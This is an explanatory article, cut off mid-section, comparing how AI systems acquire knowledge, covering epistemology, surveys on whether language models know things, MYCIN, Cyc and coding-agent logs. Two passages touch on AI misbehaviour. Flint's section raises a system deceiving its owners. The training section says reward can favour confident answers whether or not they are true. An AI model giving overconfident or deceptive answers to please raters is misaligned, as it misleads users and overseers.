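# How digital minds could come to know things: direct programming, learning, simulation and training compared

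## What it would mean for a machine to know something, and four ways it could get there

A digital mind is an artificial system that takes in, stores and uses information to guide what it says or does. The term covers today's chatbots and robots and systems nobody has built yet, and it leaves open whether any of them is conscious. Programmers can write facts and rules into such a system. Engineers can adjust it until it predicts examples well, or until its behaviour earns a high score. It can also run a model of some part of the world, or practise inside one. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the result counts as knowledge. The route by which a piece of information got into the system may also affect whether the system knows it, how well people can see what the system holds, and how far they should believe it.

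A visitor to a town asks a digital mind where the public garden is, and it correctly answers that the garden is behind the library. Whether the digital mind knows this depends on what knowing requires, which philosophers were debating long before anyone built a computer.

### Truth, belief and justification

Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, deals mostly with knowing that something is so, rather than knowing a person or knowing how to ride a bicycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) sets out the traditional analysis, in which someone knows that *p* if and only if *p* is true, the person believes *p*, and the person has justification for believing it.

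The truth requirement is easy to apply to a machine. If the council moved the garden last year, the machine does not know that it is behind the library, however firmly it answers. The belief requirement is harder to apply, because philosophers usually mean outright belief, something close to being sure, and a machine that produces a sentence has not obviously committed itself to anything. Even in people, a correct answer may not show belief. In 1966 the philosopher Colin Radford imagined a man named Albert who gets most of the answers in a history quiz right, including the year in which Queen Elizabeth died, though he thinks he is guessing. Radford held that Albert knows the date without believing it. Others reply that Albert believes it tacitly, or that he does not know it after all. A chatbot raises much the same puzzle if it gives the garden's location correctly and then withdraws the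 answer when the visitor asks whether it is sure.

The justification requirement excludes lucky guesses. If the machine picks a landmark at random and happens to pick the library, its answer is true but unjustified. Some philosophers accept a weaker, everyday sense of "know" that requires only true belief. For example, a teacher who wonders how many pupils know that Vienna is the capital of Austria just counts the right answers. Most tests of what AI systems know are scored the same way.

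Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) showed that the three conditions are still not enough, because a justified belief can be true by luck. The machine might rely on a normally excellent map that, through a printing error, shows the garden of a different town, behind that town's library. If this town's garden happens to be behind the library too, the machine's answer is true and well supported, but it hardly counts as knowledge. Epistemologists have proposed many repairs since, and none has won wide acceptance.

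They also disagree about what justification is. Reliabilists think it depends on the route to a belief, which is justified if the process that formed it mostly yields true beliefs. Alvin Goldman gave the theory its best-known form in 1979. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), he started from examples. Wishful thinking and hasty generalisation produce beliefs that seem unjustified to people, while perception, memory and good reasoning produce beliefs that seem justified. He took the difference to be how often the resulting beliefs are true. He left the required proportion vague, though it has to be well over half. Reasoning produces justified beliefs only if it starts from beliefs that are already justified, so a reliabilist has to look back through a belief's history. A reliabilist would ask how the garden machine came by its answer and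 how often answers produced that way are right.

That last question is hard because any one of the machine's answers comes from a process that fits many descriptions, each with its own success rate. Suppose the machine is right about 90% of the time over all questions, 80% over questions about places, and 40% over questions about small towns that few people write about. It is unclear which figure we should use to judge whether its answer about the garden is justified. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Some try to solve it by finding the procedure the believer's mind actually uses, others by studying how ordinary people classify ways of forming beliefs. The same problem arises when someone cites an AI system's overall accuracy as a reason to trust a particular answer.

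Internalists instead require reasons that the believer can access, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* also describes a variant that appeals to the thinker's whole mental life, accessible or not. On the access view, the machine needs a basis for its answer, such as a map that it can consult, and a disposition to output "behind the library" is not enough by itself. Laurence BonJour argued for this view in 1980 with the example of Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he or anyone else has such a power. Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City, but BonJour thought it plain that Norman has no justification for the belief.

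The case of chicken-sexers suggests the opposite. They reliably sort male from female chicks without any idea how they do it, and some philosophers conclude that a person can know something without believing it rationally. A neural network that answers questions about places correctly, but has no access to the texts it learned from, is more like Norman and the chicken-sexers than like a tourist with a map. A reliabilist could call its answers justified if its record is good enough, but an internalist would want to know what grounds it has for them.

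### Whether language models qualify

Language models have made this argument pressing. Engineers build them by adjusting a network until it predicts text well. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) took five definitions of knowledge from the philosophical literature and worked out what each would require of such a model. They treated a model as believing a statement if it gives that statement high confidence relative to alternatives, such as "behind the library" compared with "behind the station". Raw probability would not work, because a model can give a fairly high probability to almost any grammatical sentence. They then asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists, how much they agreed with each definition.

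| Definition of knowledge | What a language model would need | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | Confidence in the true statement and in everything that follows from it, and in nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | Confidence in the true statement, with a rationale that people can at least partly follow | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
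| A basic state, with no simpler parts | The statement's presence in the model's store of knowledge | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | Confidence in the true statement that comes only from aiming at truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Belief that helps prediction | Probable confidence in the true statement and in the relevant things that follow from it | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

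Two of these results need some caution. The survey's version of the true-belief definition left out the requirement of complete consistency, so the 52% agreed to a weaker definition than the one in the table. Fierro and colleagues also suspect that the word "useful" in their statement about prediction put some respondents off.

Whether a model knows a fact can depend on which definition of knowledge is used. In a small demonstration in the same paper, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, answered that platypuses are mammals. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. The model therefore does not know that platypuses are mammals under the strict true-belief definition. It does under the justified-belief definition, because it could explain correctly, step by step, why they count as mammals even though they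 lay eggs. It also passes the prediction test, since "mammals do not lay eggs" is right nearly all the time. Many people who know what a platypus is would give the same answers, which suggests that the strict definition sets too high a standard for people as well as models.

When asked whether the language models of 2024 knew anything, 11% of the philosophers said yes and 54% said no. The computer scientists split almost evenly, with 34% saying yes and 31% no. When asked whether such models could know things in theory, 24% of the philosophers said yes and 33% no, compared with 55% and 21% of the computer scientists. The groups are small (11% of the philosophers is about six people), so only the large gaps deserve much weight. Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists denied that any non-human entity can know things, so much of the philosophers' resistance seems to concern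 language models in particular.

One response is to grant the models a kind of knowledge of their own. In 2024 the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L.A. Paul proposed that language models have "instrumental knowledge", a set of abilities to produce outputs that suit a given task and are roughly true. They take this success as evidence that the model has inferred the structure of the task. They contrast it with people's "worldly" knowledge, which draws on structured models of things and their causes. The garden machine has instrumental knowledge if it can give the location, rephrase it and fit it into a plan for an afternoon. To have worldly knowledge, it would need something like a layout of the town, from which it could work out how the walk changes when a bridge closes. Yildirim and Paul allow that a model could recover some worldly knowledge, depending on whether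 its tasks make a fuller picture worth building.

The proposal keeps the classical truth condition in an approximate form and applies it to the machine's outputs. It replaces belief with ability, so nobody has to decide whether the machine is sure of anything. The old split over justification remains. An internalist would be unsatisfied because a machine can have an ability without being able to give reasons, and a reliabilist would still want to know how often the ability produces true answers and over what range of questions.

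Goddu, Noë and Thompson argue in *LLMs don't know anything* that a language model is a tool like a map, and that only the people who make and use it have knowledge. "The map does not know the way home," they write. They also give the example of someone who watches coloured lights on a wall turn green, yellow and red, over and over. That person can predict the next colour without any idea that a traffic light outside produces the pattern, or of what would change it. No amount of such prediction, they hold, adds up to an understanding of what it is to make something happen. People get that understanding from their own actions and from watching others act.

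If the comparison with tools works, it excludes every present digital mind, since people build all of them for their own purposes. It therefore gives no reason to prefer a programmed machine to one that learned. The argument about causes applies most strongly to a system that has only predicted text. It applies less to one that has acted, even inside a simulation, and registered what changed, though Goddu and colleagues deny that language models do anything at all. The way children come to understand causes also does not prove that there is no other way.

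More recent writing has not settled the dispute. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026) locates the intelligence in the people whose discourse the models absorb. Part of the evidence is "overshadowing", in which a model misses a small change of wording that makes the usual answer nonsense, because a settled body of writing dominates the topic. A panel of models and a panel of people gave starkly different responses to a newly invented version of the Monty Hall problem, a well-known puzzle about prizes behind doors. The same article predicts that the models will soon match people again, so this failure alone cannot show where the intelligence lies. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, which better test scores will not resolve if they are right.

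### Why correlation is not enough

On any of these accounts, something in the machine has to be about the garden. A machine's internal state can carry information about where the garden is by varying with its location. In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, Alex Flint (2021) tried to define knowledge in terms of this kind of correlation but found no definition that held up. Flint works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in ways that benefit people, and he wanted to be able to examine the inside of a system, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, and tell whether it had picked up sophisticated knowledge of human psychology. Asking the system would be unreliable, since it might be deceiving its owners.

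He first considered whether knowledge accumulates in a region of the world when that region comes to look more like its surroundings, as a sheet of paper does when someone draws a map of a town on it. This idea doesn't fit a map stored in computer memory, which is a string of ones and zeros and looks nothing like the town.

Mutual information avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on what things look like. It measures how much one thing's state reduces uncertainty about another's. For a machine M and the world W, I(M;W) = H(W) − H(W|M), where H(W) is the uncertainty about the world, in bits, and H(W|M) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the machine's state. If the garden is equally likely to be at any of eight sites, and the right site can always be worked out from the machine's state, the mutual information is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. But almost everything carries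 information in this sense. Light from the Earth leaves minute traces on a rock in orbit, so the rock steadily gains mutual information with human affairs, but Flint did not think that the rock thereby comes to know about them.

He tried limiting the definition to systems with a digital layer, meaning high-level patterns, such as the bits in a computer, whose changes one can predict without following the underlying physics. That excludes the rock, but it ranks a computer that merely records everything above a person who forgets the details but builds models and acts on them. He therefore considered whether knowledge accumulates when a thing's behaviour becomes more finely tuned to its particular surroundings. His counterexample was a ship that sinks after its crew has charted a coastline but before anyone can use the chart. Knowledge seems to have accumulated on board even though it never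 guided any action.

One reader defended mutual information by accepting the awkward result that the rock, described in full physical detail, does hold all that knowledge. The reader argued that the rock loses the knowledge only when one treats it as a plain lump of stone. Flint replied that he cared about information that is ready for action. He would worry less about a vacuum cleaner storing videos of people than about it building an understanding of people from those videos. Information can be ready for action without being used, so the sunken chart might still qualify under Flint's standard.

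The eight sites also show another weakness of correlation. A machine could always name the site after the true one, or the first site when the garden is at the last. Every answer would be wrong, yet the machine's state would still carry 3 bits about the garden, because anyone who knew the rule could work out the right site. A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it, which a mere correlation can't be. Some philosophers think a state comes to represent something through its history, specifically through what evolution or training kept it for.

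### Four routes

In direct programming, people, or programs acting for them, explicitly write a fact, rule or procedure into the system. For example, a town clerk might type "garden: behind the library" into a table, or a programmer might write a rule that looks up every location on the official map.

Learning from data needs no such entry. An algorithm adjusts the system's parameters so that the system predicts examples better. In a neural network, these parameters are numbers called weights, which hold what the network has learned. Suppose a network is trained to predict the next word in thousands of guidebooks and local newspapers, some of which say "the garden is behind the library". Each time that phrase comes up, the algorithm shifts the weights slightly so that the network gives "library" a higher probability after "the garden is behind the". The fact need not be stored in any single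 weight.

Training by reward also adjusts the parameters so that the system's behaviour earns a higher score. A delivery robot might get a point whenever it reaches the garden, or a chatbot whenever a visitor approves of its answer. The score measures how well the system did and need not include the correct answer.

Simulation means running a model of something to find out about it or to practise in it. The word covers three different activities. First, a robot can practise by driving through a virtual copy of the town ten thousand times, in which case its weights change, usually through reward. Second, a machine can run a model to answer a question, and its weights can stay the same. Given a street plan and a walking speed, it can compute how long the walk to the garden takes when the bridge is closed, even if nobody has written that down. Third, brain emulation simulates a particular brain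 in enough detail to reproduce what that brain does. Nobody has done this for a human being. An emulation of the town's head gardener would have the garden's location from the start, because the gardener had learned it by walking there.

Engineers use the word "training" for both learning from data and training by reward, which hides a difference between them. In both cases an algorithm adjusts weights, but it adjusts them towards different goals, so the two methods can produce different errors. Learning from data pushes a system towards matching its examples, which will be false if the guidebooks are out of date. Reward pushes it towards whatever scores well. If visitors rate the chatbot before they set out, "just behind the library, you can't miss it" may do better than "I'm not certain", whether or not the garden is there.

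Most real systems mix the routes. A typical chatbot first learns from a broad range of text, which is called pretraining. Narrower rounds of training, called fine-tuning, then adapt it using examples or rewards. Developers then add written instructions and often connect the model to a database or a calculator. All of these may contribute to its answer about the garden. It therefore makes more sense to ask which route a particular piece of information took than to assign one route to the whole machine. The answer depends on provenance, the record of where the information came from, which may not exist for a learned fact.

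### Turing's child machine

Researchers have compared these routes since the field began. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) wanted a machine that could pass for a person in written conversation, and he first considered programming an adult mind directly. He guessed that the program would need no more than about a billion binary digits. He was writing about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish it if they discarded none of their work. He concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable."

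Turing's alternative was to program a child's mind and educate it. He pictured the child's brain as a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", simple enough for someone to program. The experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can look for a change that will fix it.

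Turing expected reward and punishment to be part of the machine's education, and he had already tried them on a machine of his own, with modest success. But he saw that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the pupil gets at most one bit of information from each reward or punishment. Identifying one of eight possible sites for a garden would take three yes-or-no signals, while a single sentence could name it. A child who had to discover the text of a poem this way, with a blow for every wrong guess, "would probably feel very sore indeed". Turing therefore wanted a second, "unemotional" channel through which the teacher could give the machine orders in a language. He also considered a machine that would be partly programmed and partly taught, with a complete system of logic built in from the start and a store of propositions that it would sort into established facts, conjectures,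 proved theorems and statements given by an authority.

Turing expected the teacher of such a machine to be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, though still able to some extent to predict what it would do. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer aims to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. He thus foresaw opacity, the condition in which people cannot follow a system's relevant workings, as a drawback of educating a machine instead of programming it. He also foresaw that the machine would be fallible, which he counted as an advantage if it had to pass for human. Learned processes do not give a completely certain result, he observed, and if they did, they could not be unlearned.

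## Direct programming: facts and rules written in by hand or as code

Turing judged that programming an adult mind by hand would take too long. In the 1970s researchers tried the smaller task of writing a specialist's knowledge of one narrow subject into a computer, and called the result an expert system. It stores its knowledge as facts and if-then rules. A separate program, the inference engine, applies the rules to each case, so people can add or correct a rule without rewriting the engine. Direct programming also includes simpler things, such as a chess program's hand-written formula for judging a position, but expert systems show more clearly what the method can achieve and what its drawbacks are.

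### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

MYCIN was an expert system that advised doctors on treating meningitis and blood infections. Its builders at Stanford University interviewed infectious-disease specialists and turned what they said into rules. In *Details of the Consultation System*, Shortliffe (1976) gives the example of a specialist who explained that an organism is likely to be one of the harmful bacteria usually associated with its point of entry into the body, unless its shape, its reaction to a dye or its need for oxygen rules that out. Shortliffe called this a "horrendous sounding rule", but it took only a few lines of code. MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

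A simpler rule applies to an organism that is gram-negative (a standard dye test gives a negative result), rod-shaped and aerobic (it grows in air). Together, these traits are "strongly suggestive evidence" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. The specialists gave this rule a certainty factor of 0.8, on a scale from −1 for a definitely false statement to +1 for a definitely true one. Zero means there is no evidence or the evidence balances out.

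Suppose the laboratory is sure about the dye and the shape, but the certainty that the organism is aerobic is only 0.75. MYCIN takes the lowest of the three values, 0.75, as its certainty in the whole "if" part, and multiplies it by the rule's own 0.8. The result is 0.6. Now suppose that another rule, invented for this example, supports the same conclusion from the patient's recent surgery with a certainty of 0.5. MYCIN combines the two:

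CF = CF1 + CF2(1 − CF1) = 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8

The first rule leaves the conclusion 0.4 short of full certainty, and the second rule closes half of that gap, raising the certainty to 0.8. The order of the rules makes no difference, and further supporting rules bring the total closer to 1 without passing it. The conclusion can then serve as the "if" part of another rule. If an invented third rule recommends a particular drug against this family with a factor of 0.9, MYCIN's certainty in the recommendation is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72.

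Linking rules in this way is called chaining. MYCIN chained its rules backwards, starting from the question it had to answer. It found the rules that could answer that question, then looked for other rules that could establish their conditions. When it needed a fact such as a test result, it prompted the doctor to enter it.

A certainty factor represents a change in someone's belief when a piece of evidence comes in, not a probability, as Heckerman (2016) explains in *The Certainty-Factor Model*. In MYCIN, the number could also reflect other considerations, such as how dangerous an infection would be to miss. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by members of the MYCIN project, gives the example of *Pseudomonas*, which often kills burned patients and resists most common antibiotics. Other organisms infect burns too, but the rules gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight so that doctors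 would not overlook it when choosing a treatment.

### How MYCIN compared with doctors

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, compared the system's treatment recommendations with those of people. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital. MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians and a medical student worked from the same written summaries and recommended drugs for each patient. Yu and colleagues added the treatment the hospital had actually given. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the recommendations, without knowing that a computer had produced some of them.

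| Source of the recommendation | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases in which most raters accepted it (out of 10) | Cases in which it missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford faculty specialists, average | 55.5% (range 42.5% to 62.5%) | 4.4 | 0 or 1 each |
| Infectious-disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
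| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it beat the best faculty specialist by only two ratings out of eighty. With just ten cases, the test can show only that MYCIN did about as well as the specialists and much better than the student. The raters also disagreed with one another. In one case, four of them recommended penicillin, as MYCIN did, while the other four rejected its advice because they would have added a second drug. People also wrote the case summaries, so the test did not cover noticing the symptoms.

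The exact certainty factors mattered little. In 1979 two members of the project, Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper, reran the same ten cases with coarser numbers. When they rounded every factor to 0, 0.5 or 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the recommended drugs changed in only three. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, this is probably because one drug often works against many organisms. MYCIN's success seems to have come mostly from the content of its rules, and much less from fine-tuning the numbers.

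### McCarthy's case for telling a machine things

The computer scientist John McCarthy argued for writing knowledge into machines at a conference in December 1958, long before MYCIN. His eventual goal, stated in *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960), was programs that learn from experience as effectively as people do. He held that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it.

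McCarthy started from Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which improved by adjusting the weight it gave to various features of a position. Checkers players also use a strategic principle called the opposition. McCarthy thought that no existing or proposed scheme could discover anything so abstract, and he later explained why. Some kinds of play were impossible under any setting of the program's weights. A machine could in principle try every possible program instead, but useful programs are extremely rare, and a small improvement in behaviour may require a large and complicated change in the code. McCarthy compared this to making random changes to an animal's blueprints, which would usually produce "a wart or a failure of parts to meet". He concluded that a learning machine needs to represent things in a way that makes useful changes simple to express. For abstract ideas, the only such representation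 he knew was language.

McCarthy proposed the "advice taker", a program that would accept statements of fact and work out their consequences. The commands that make up most of an ordinary program depend heavily on their order and on the state of the machine when it carries them out. Facts depend much less on either, so a person could add one later without knowing much about the program. In McCarthy's example, someone at a desk at home wants to get to the airport. The machine has facts about where the desk, the car and the airport are, and general rules about where one can walk and drive. It should deduce from these that the person should walk to the car and then drive. The general rules mean that nobody has to write a separate fact for driving between each pair of places, of which a county with a thousand places would have 499,500.

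The argument contains a weaker claim and a stronger one. The weaker claim, which is hard to dispute, is that a system cannot learn something if none of its possible states would amount to having learned it. McCarthy said nearly the same in his 1983 lecture *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, where he argued that a program must be able to represent a change in its behaviour before it can learn it. The stronger claim is that people must be able to state the change to the machine in sentences. Modern neural networks count against the stronger claim, because their weights can produce an enormous range of behaviour, and training finds the right settings although nobody could have dictated them.

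At the conference, the philosopher and logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said the proposal belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He asked how a machine with millions of stored facts would pick out the few that mattered. He also doubted that the conclusion followed, since a taxi might be cheaper and the right choice depends on the time of the flight. He thought a sound deduction would be many orders of magnitude more complicated. McCarthy replied that he had meant the example as an aid to thinking about reasoning. He agreed that practical problems would need a more complex model, but he expected the complexity to be easy to add once the conceptual difficulties were solved in the small case.

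### Where hand-written rules break down

MYCIN dealt with a small part of medicine, and even there the rules were hard to obtain. AI researchers called this the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reprints emails from 1976 in which the team discusses it. Victor Yu, who was writing the meningitis rules, often had trouble deciding which certainty factors to give them. Jan Aikins wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a rule without making the system worse. She also passed on a Stanford professor's warning that specialists elsewhere would probably disagree with whatever numbers Stanford chose.

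Experts cannot explain some of what they know, even when interviewed. Chicken-sexers, for example, could not dictate their rules to a programmer, because they do not know them. Lenat and Marcus (2023) want AI systems to hold far more explicit knowledge, but in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* they concede that English may not be able to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener.

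A rule-based system can also fail suddenly in situations its programmers did not anticipate. McCarthy called such systems "brittle", meaning hard to extend and usually unable to recognise their own limits. If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of fluid loss long before the two weeks were over. MYCIN had no rules about fluid loss and could not represent death. It failed more safely when told of a newly discovered bacterium, because it replied "unrecognized response", whereas the cholera advice looked like any other recommendation. McCarthy noted that a doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea as well, so the system worked reasonably well as long as its user supplied the common sense.

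Adding rules can make a system worse, because rules interact. MYCIN originally scored a hypothesis by totalling the evidence for it and subtracting the total evidence against it. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring the total in favour to 0.999, and a single opposing rule of 0.8 would cut the result to 0.199. MYCIN treated anything up to 0.2 as unknown, so one rule could cancel all the others. Around 1977, the team began dividing the difference by 1 minus the smaller total, which in this example gives 0.199 ÷ 0.2, or just over 0.99.

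Heckerman found a deeper problem, which he illustrated with a burglar alarm. Suppose one rule treats the alarm as evidence of a burglary, and another treats an earthquake as evidence that the alarm has gone off. A radio report of an earthquake then makes the alarm more certain, which in turn makes a burglary more certain. A sensible person would instead think a burglary less likely, because the earthquake explains the alarm. Adding a rule that earthquakes count against burglary would give the wrong result when nobody has heard an alarm, since an earthquake then has no bearing on burglary. To get every case right, the programmer would need a separate rule for every combination of observations, and ten yes-or-no observations have 1,024 combinations.

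Evidence from a shared source causes a similar error. If three news reports each support a claim with a factor of 0.5, MYCIN's formula gives 0.875, even if all three reporters copied the same agency. Logical rules do not have this weakness. If two lines are parallel, they never meet, however one found out that they are parallel. Heckerman recommended belief networks, in which experts write down by hand what directly affects what and how strongly. These networks handle both the earthquake and the copied reports. Hand-written knowledge therefore need not have this fault, which comes from the way certainty factors combine evidence.

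### Cyc, the longest test

Douglas Lenat set out to supply the common sense that expert systems lacked. In the 1970s he had written a program that searched for interesting mathematical ideas, and it made promising discoveries before running out of new ones. This, and similar trouble with its successor, convinced him that a machine needs a broad base of everyday knowledge. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write that knowledge in by hand. Lenat (1995) described it as an expert system whose subject was all everyday objects and actions. Its entries included the facts that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table.

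Such facts rarely appear in books, because writers assume that readers already know them. Cyc's staff looked for them by taking random pieces of text and asking what the writer had taken for granted. Lenat and Marcus give the example of a sentence about a horse being led into a barn "while its head was still wet". A reader can tell whose head was wet because horses have heads and barns do not. The staff would write that down in formal logic, then generalise it as far as they could while keeping it true in normal cases, for example to "animals have heads". Generalising also reduced the number of rules they had to write. Stating separately that a moose is not a mouse, and so on for the 10,000 most common kinds of living things, would take about a hundred million rules. Cyc's staff instead pointed it to the standard biological classification and added one rule: two groups have no members in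 common unless one is part of the other.

When a new entry contradicted an old one, a software tool flagged the conflict for the staff. Often both entries were right in different circumstances, such as different years, so the staff assigned each to its own context. The system could then hold conflicting statements without treating both as true everywhere, though people still had to decide where each one applied.

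Reasoning with so much material was also difficult. Cyc's logic could express statements about what one government wants another to believe, but a general method for drawing conclusions in such an expressive logic is very slow. The team added more than 1,100 specialised reasoners for tasks such as solving quadratic equations or working out that Austin is in the Milky Way. They kept the general method as a last resort, but switched it off after Lenat noticed that more than a million queries in a row had used it without getting an answer in time. When Cyc was too slow at a practical task, the team showed its reasoning to human experts and asked how they skipped so many steps. The answers often led the team to add another specialised reasoner.

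In 1991 Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, defended this approach in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*. They argued that intelligent behaviour depends above all on knowing a great deal about the world, and that people would have to write in much of this knowledge first, because a program must already know a lot before it can learn much by reading. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, replied in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* that they neglected how the meaning of a stored sentence depends on the situation and on how the system uses it. For example, the meaning of "The garden is behind the library" can depend on where the speaker is standing.

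Cyc's contexts partly answer the point about situations, since a programmer can record where and when a statement holds. The point about use is harder to answer by adding statements. Cyc's staff could write down that a horse's head is about a tenth the size of its body, but that statement alone does not enable a machine to recognise a horse.

By 2023 Cyc had taken about 2,000 person-years of work. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, puts its size at about 30 million hand-written entries and its cost at $200 million. Lenat had predicted that once Cyc had enough knowledge, it would learn by reading and running its own experiments. Liu concludes that this never happened and that the project failed.

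Cyc found paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how it flagged a possible case of insider dealing by combining an organisational chart, which showed that two people had once sat next to each other, with the everyday fact it contained that people who sit together know each other. But Liu found no sign that Cyc's common sense gave it an advantage over ordinary business software, and it never took part in public benchmark tests.

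Lenat and Marcus describe Cyc more favourably. It can answer questions that nobody wrote in, such as how many thumbs Lincoln's great-grandmother had, and it can list every step and source behind an answer. They propose combining it with language models, which produce fluent text but no such record. However, Lenat built Cyc, and their account gives no overall measure of how often its answers are right. The evidence is therefore better on what it took to build Cyc than on how well it worked. It does show that forty years of writing by hand did not bring Lenat to the point where the machine could take over, a step that his and Feigenbaum's argument required.

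### Knowledge written as code

People still program machines directly, but language models now write much of the code. A coding agent is a language model that writes code, runs it and uses the result to choose its next step. *Knowledge as Code* (Monperrus, 2026) treats what such agents write as a form of knowledge, expressed in a programming language or machine-readable data format, that someone can check by running it. Monperrus follows the philosopher Karl Popper in allowing that knowledge can exist without a knower, as in a library, so he does not have to decide whether the machine believes anything.

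Monperrus compares code with speech, writing and the weights of language models on thirteen properties. Some concern keeping and handling knowledge: whether it lasts, and whether people can copy it exactly, find and correct a single item, build on it, and trace its origin. Others concern how precise the medium is and how much it can express. The rest include whether a machine can execute the knowledge, check it and repeat the check later, and whether the medium helps people discover new things. In his view, code is the first medium with all thirteen.

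Code may not meet Monperrus's requirement of expressiveness, which is only that a medium can state most of what we know. Cyc's experience suggests that much everyday knowledge is very hard to write down formally. His claim about checking also needs qualifying, because a test only compares the code with some standard. If a programmer writes the wrong expected answer into the test, code that gives that answer will pass.

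Knowledge can enter code in two ways. Encoding turns existing written knowledge, such as a formula in a textbook, into a form that a machine can run. Learning by execution means running code to find out something that nobody had written down, and then writing the result into the program. Monperrus illustrates both with a simplified program for a radiotherapy machine, which calculates how much radiation reaches a given depth in water, a stand-in for the body:

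dose = output per unit × number of units × e^(−0.0494 × depth in cm)

The programmer takes the figure 0.0494, which describes how quickly water absorbs the radiation, from a physics reference table and writes it into the code. No table lists the output of this particular machine, so the programmer runs a short piece of code, which Monperrus calls a probe, to read a detector. At a depth of 10 cm, 100 units deliver 0.667 gray (the gray is the standard unit of radiation dose). Working backwards through the formula, the programmer gets an output of about 0.0109 gray per unit and writes that into the code too. The program can now calculate that 200 units would deliver about 1.71 gray at 5 cm, although nobody measured that dose.

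The absorption of radiation in water will not change, but the machine's output may drift. The program therefore includes a test that repeats the measurement and fails if the calculated dose is off by 2% or more. The test works because it is connected to a detector, without which the code would keep giving the old answer.

To see how often agents learn in this way, Monperrus examined the logs of 29,260 sessions in which coding agents had worked for him between February and October 2026. About a quarter of the lines of code they wrote were probes, which ran once and were not saved. He then looked more closely at the 24,957 edits to saved code or data in 7,929 sessions with one agent, Claude Code. He counted an edit as learned by execution if it contained a distinctive number or name that had first appeared in the output of a program the agent ran.

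By this measure, 11.6% of the edits were learned by execution, and they contained 27.9% of all edited lines. When Monperrus matched sessions with the output of unrelated ones, only 0.12% of edits qualified, so chance explains very little of the result. He regards the figures as minimums, because an agent may respond to an error without copying anything from the error message. But the figure for lines could be too high, because one matching number was enough to count a whole edit, including any lines the agent could have written without running anything.

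Another 31.4% of the edits drew on existing files. The remaining 57% drew on what the agent already had, either in its model's weights or from material it had read by other means, which the study could not separate. Here a learned system may be supplying the knowledge that a specialist once supplied for MYCIN. This eases the old bottleneck, since nobody needs to interview an expert for each rule, but it also means a person can read the resulting line of code and still have no record of where the fact in it came from.

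Monperrus also checked whether the agents' observations still held by rerunning a random sample of 400 past probes. Most reruns were uninformative, for example because a folder no longer existed or the test environment blocked the probe. Of the 109 informative reruns, 78 (71.6%) produced the same result as before. In the other 31, something had changed, such as a data file or the version of a tool. Older observations were not clearly less likely to hold than recent ones. The sample excluded every probe that needed the internet, so it mostly covers facts about Monperrus's own computer, and facts about online services may go out of date faster.

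All these figures come from one researcher's work, mainly on experimental software and mostly in Python. He had also instructed his agents to write tests, which other developers may not do. The logs contain private data, so other researchers can reuse his methods but cannot check his results against the original sessions. Monperrus values being able to check code, but even in this collection, 33 of the 41 projects that agents wrote entirely by themselves contained no tests.

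## Learning from data: how examples become knowledge, and which facts they cannot support

Cyc's staff could not write down what a horse looks like in a form that let a machine recognise one. A neural network can learn to recognise horses from labelled photographs without anyone stating the rule. Learning from examples works well when the examples share a pattern, but badly for facts that follow none, such as people's birthdays. Even where there is a pattern, a network can predict accurately without having found the law behind it.

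### From a prediction to a change in the weights

Suppose a training text contains the sentence "The garden is behind the library." The network receives the words before "library" and gives every possible next word a probability. (Language models work with tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words.) For simplicity, suppose only "library" and "station" are possible, and the network gives each a probability of 0.5.

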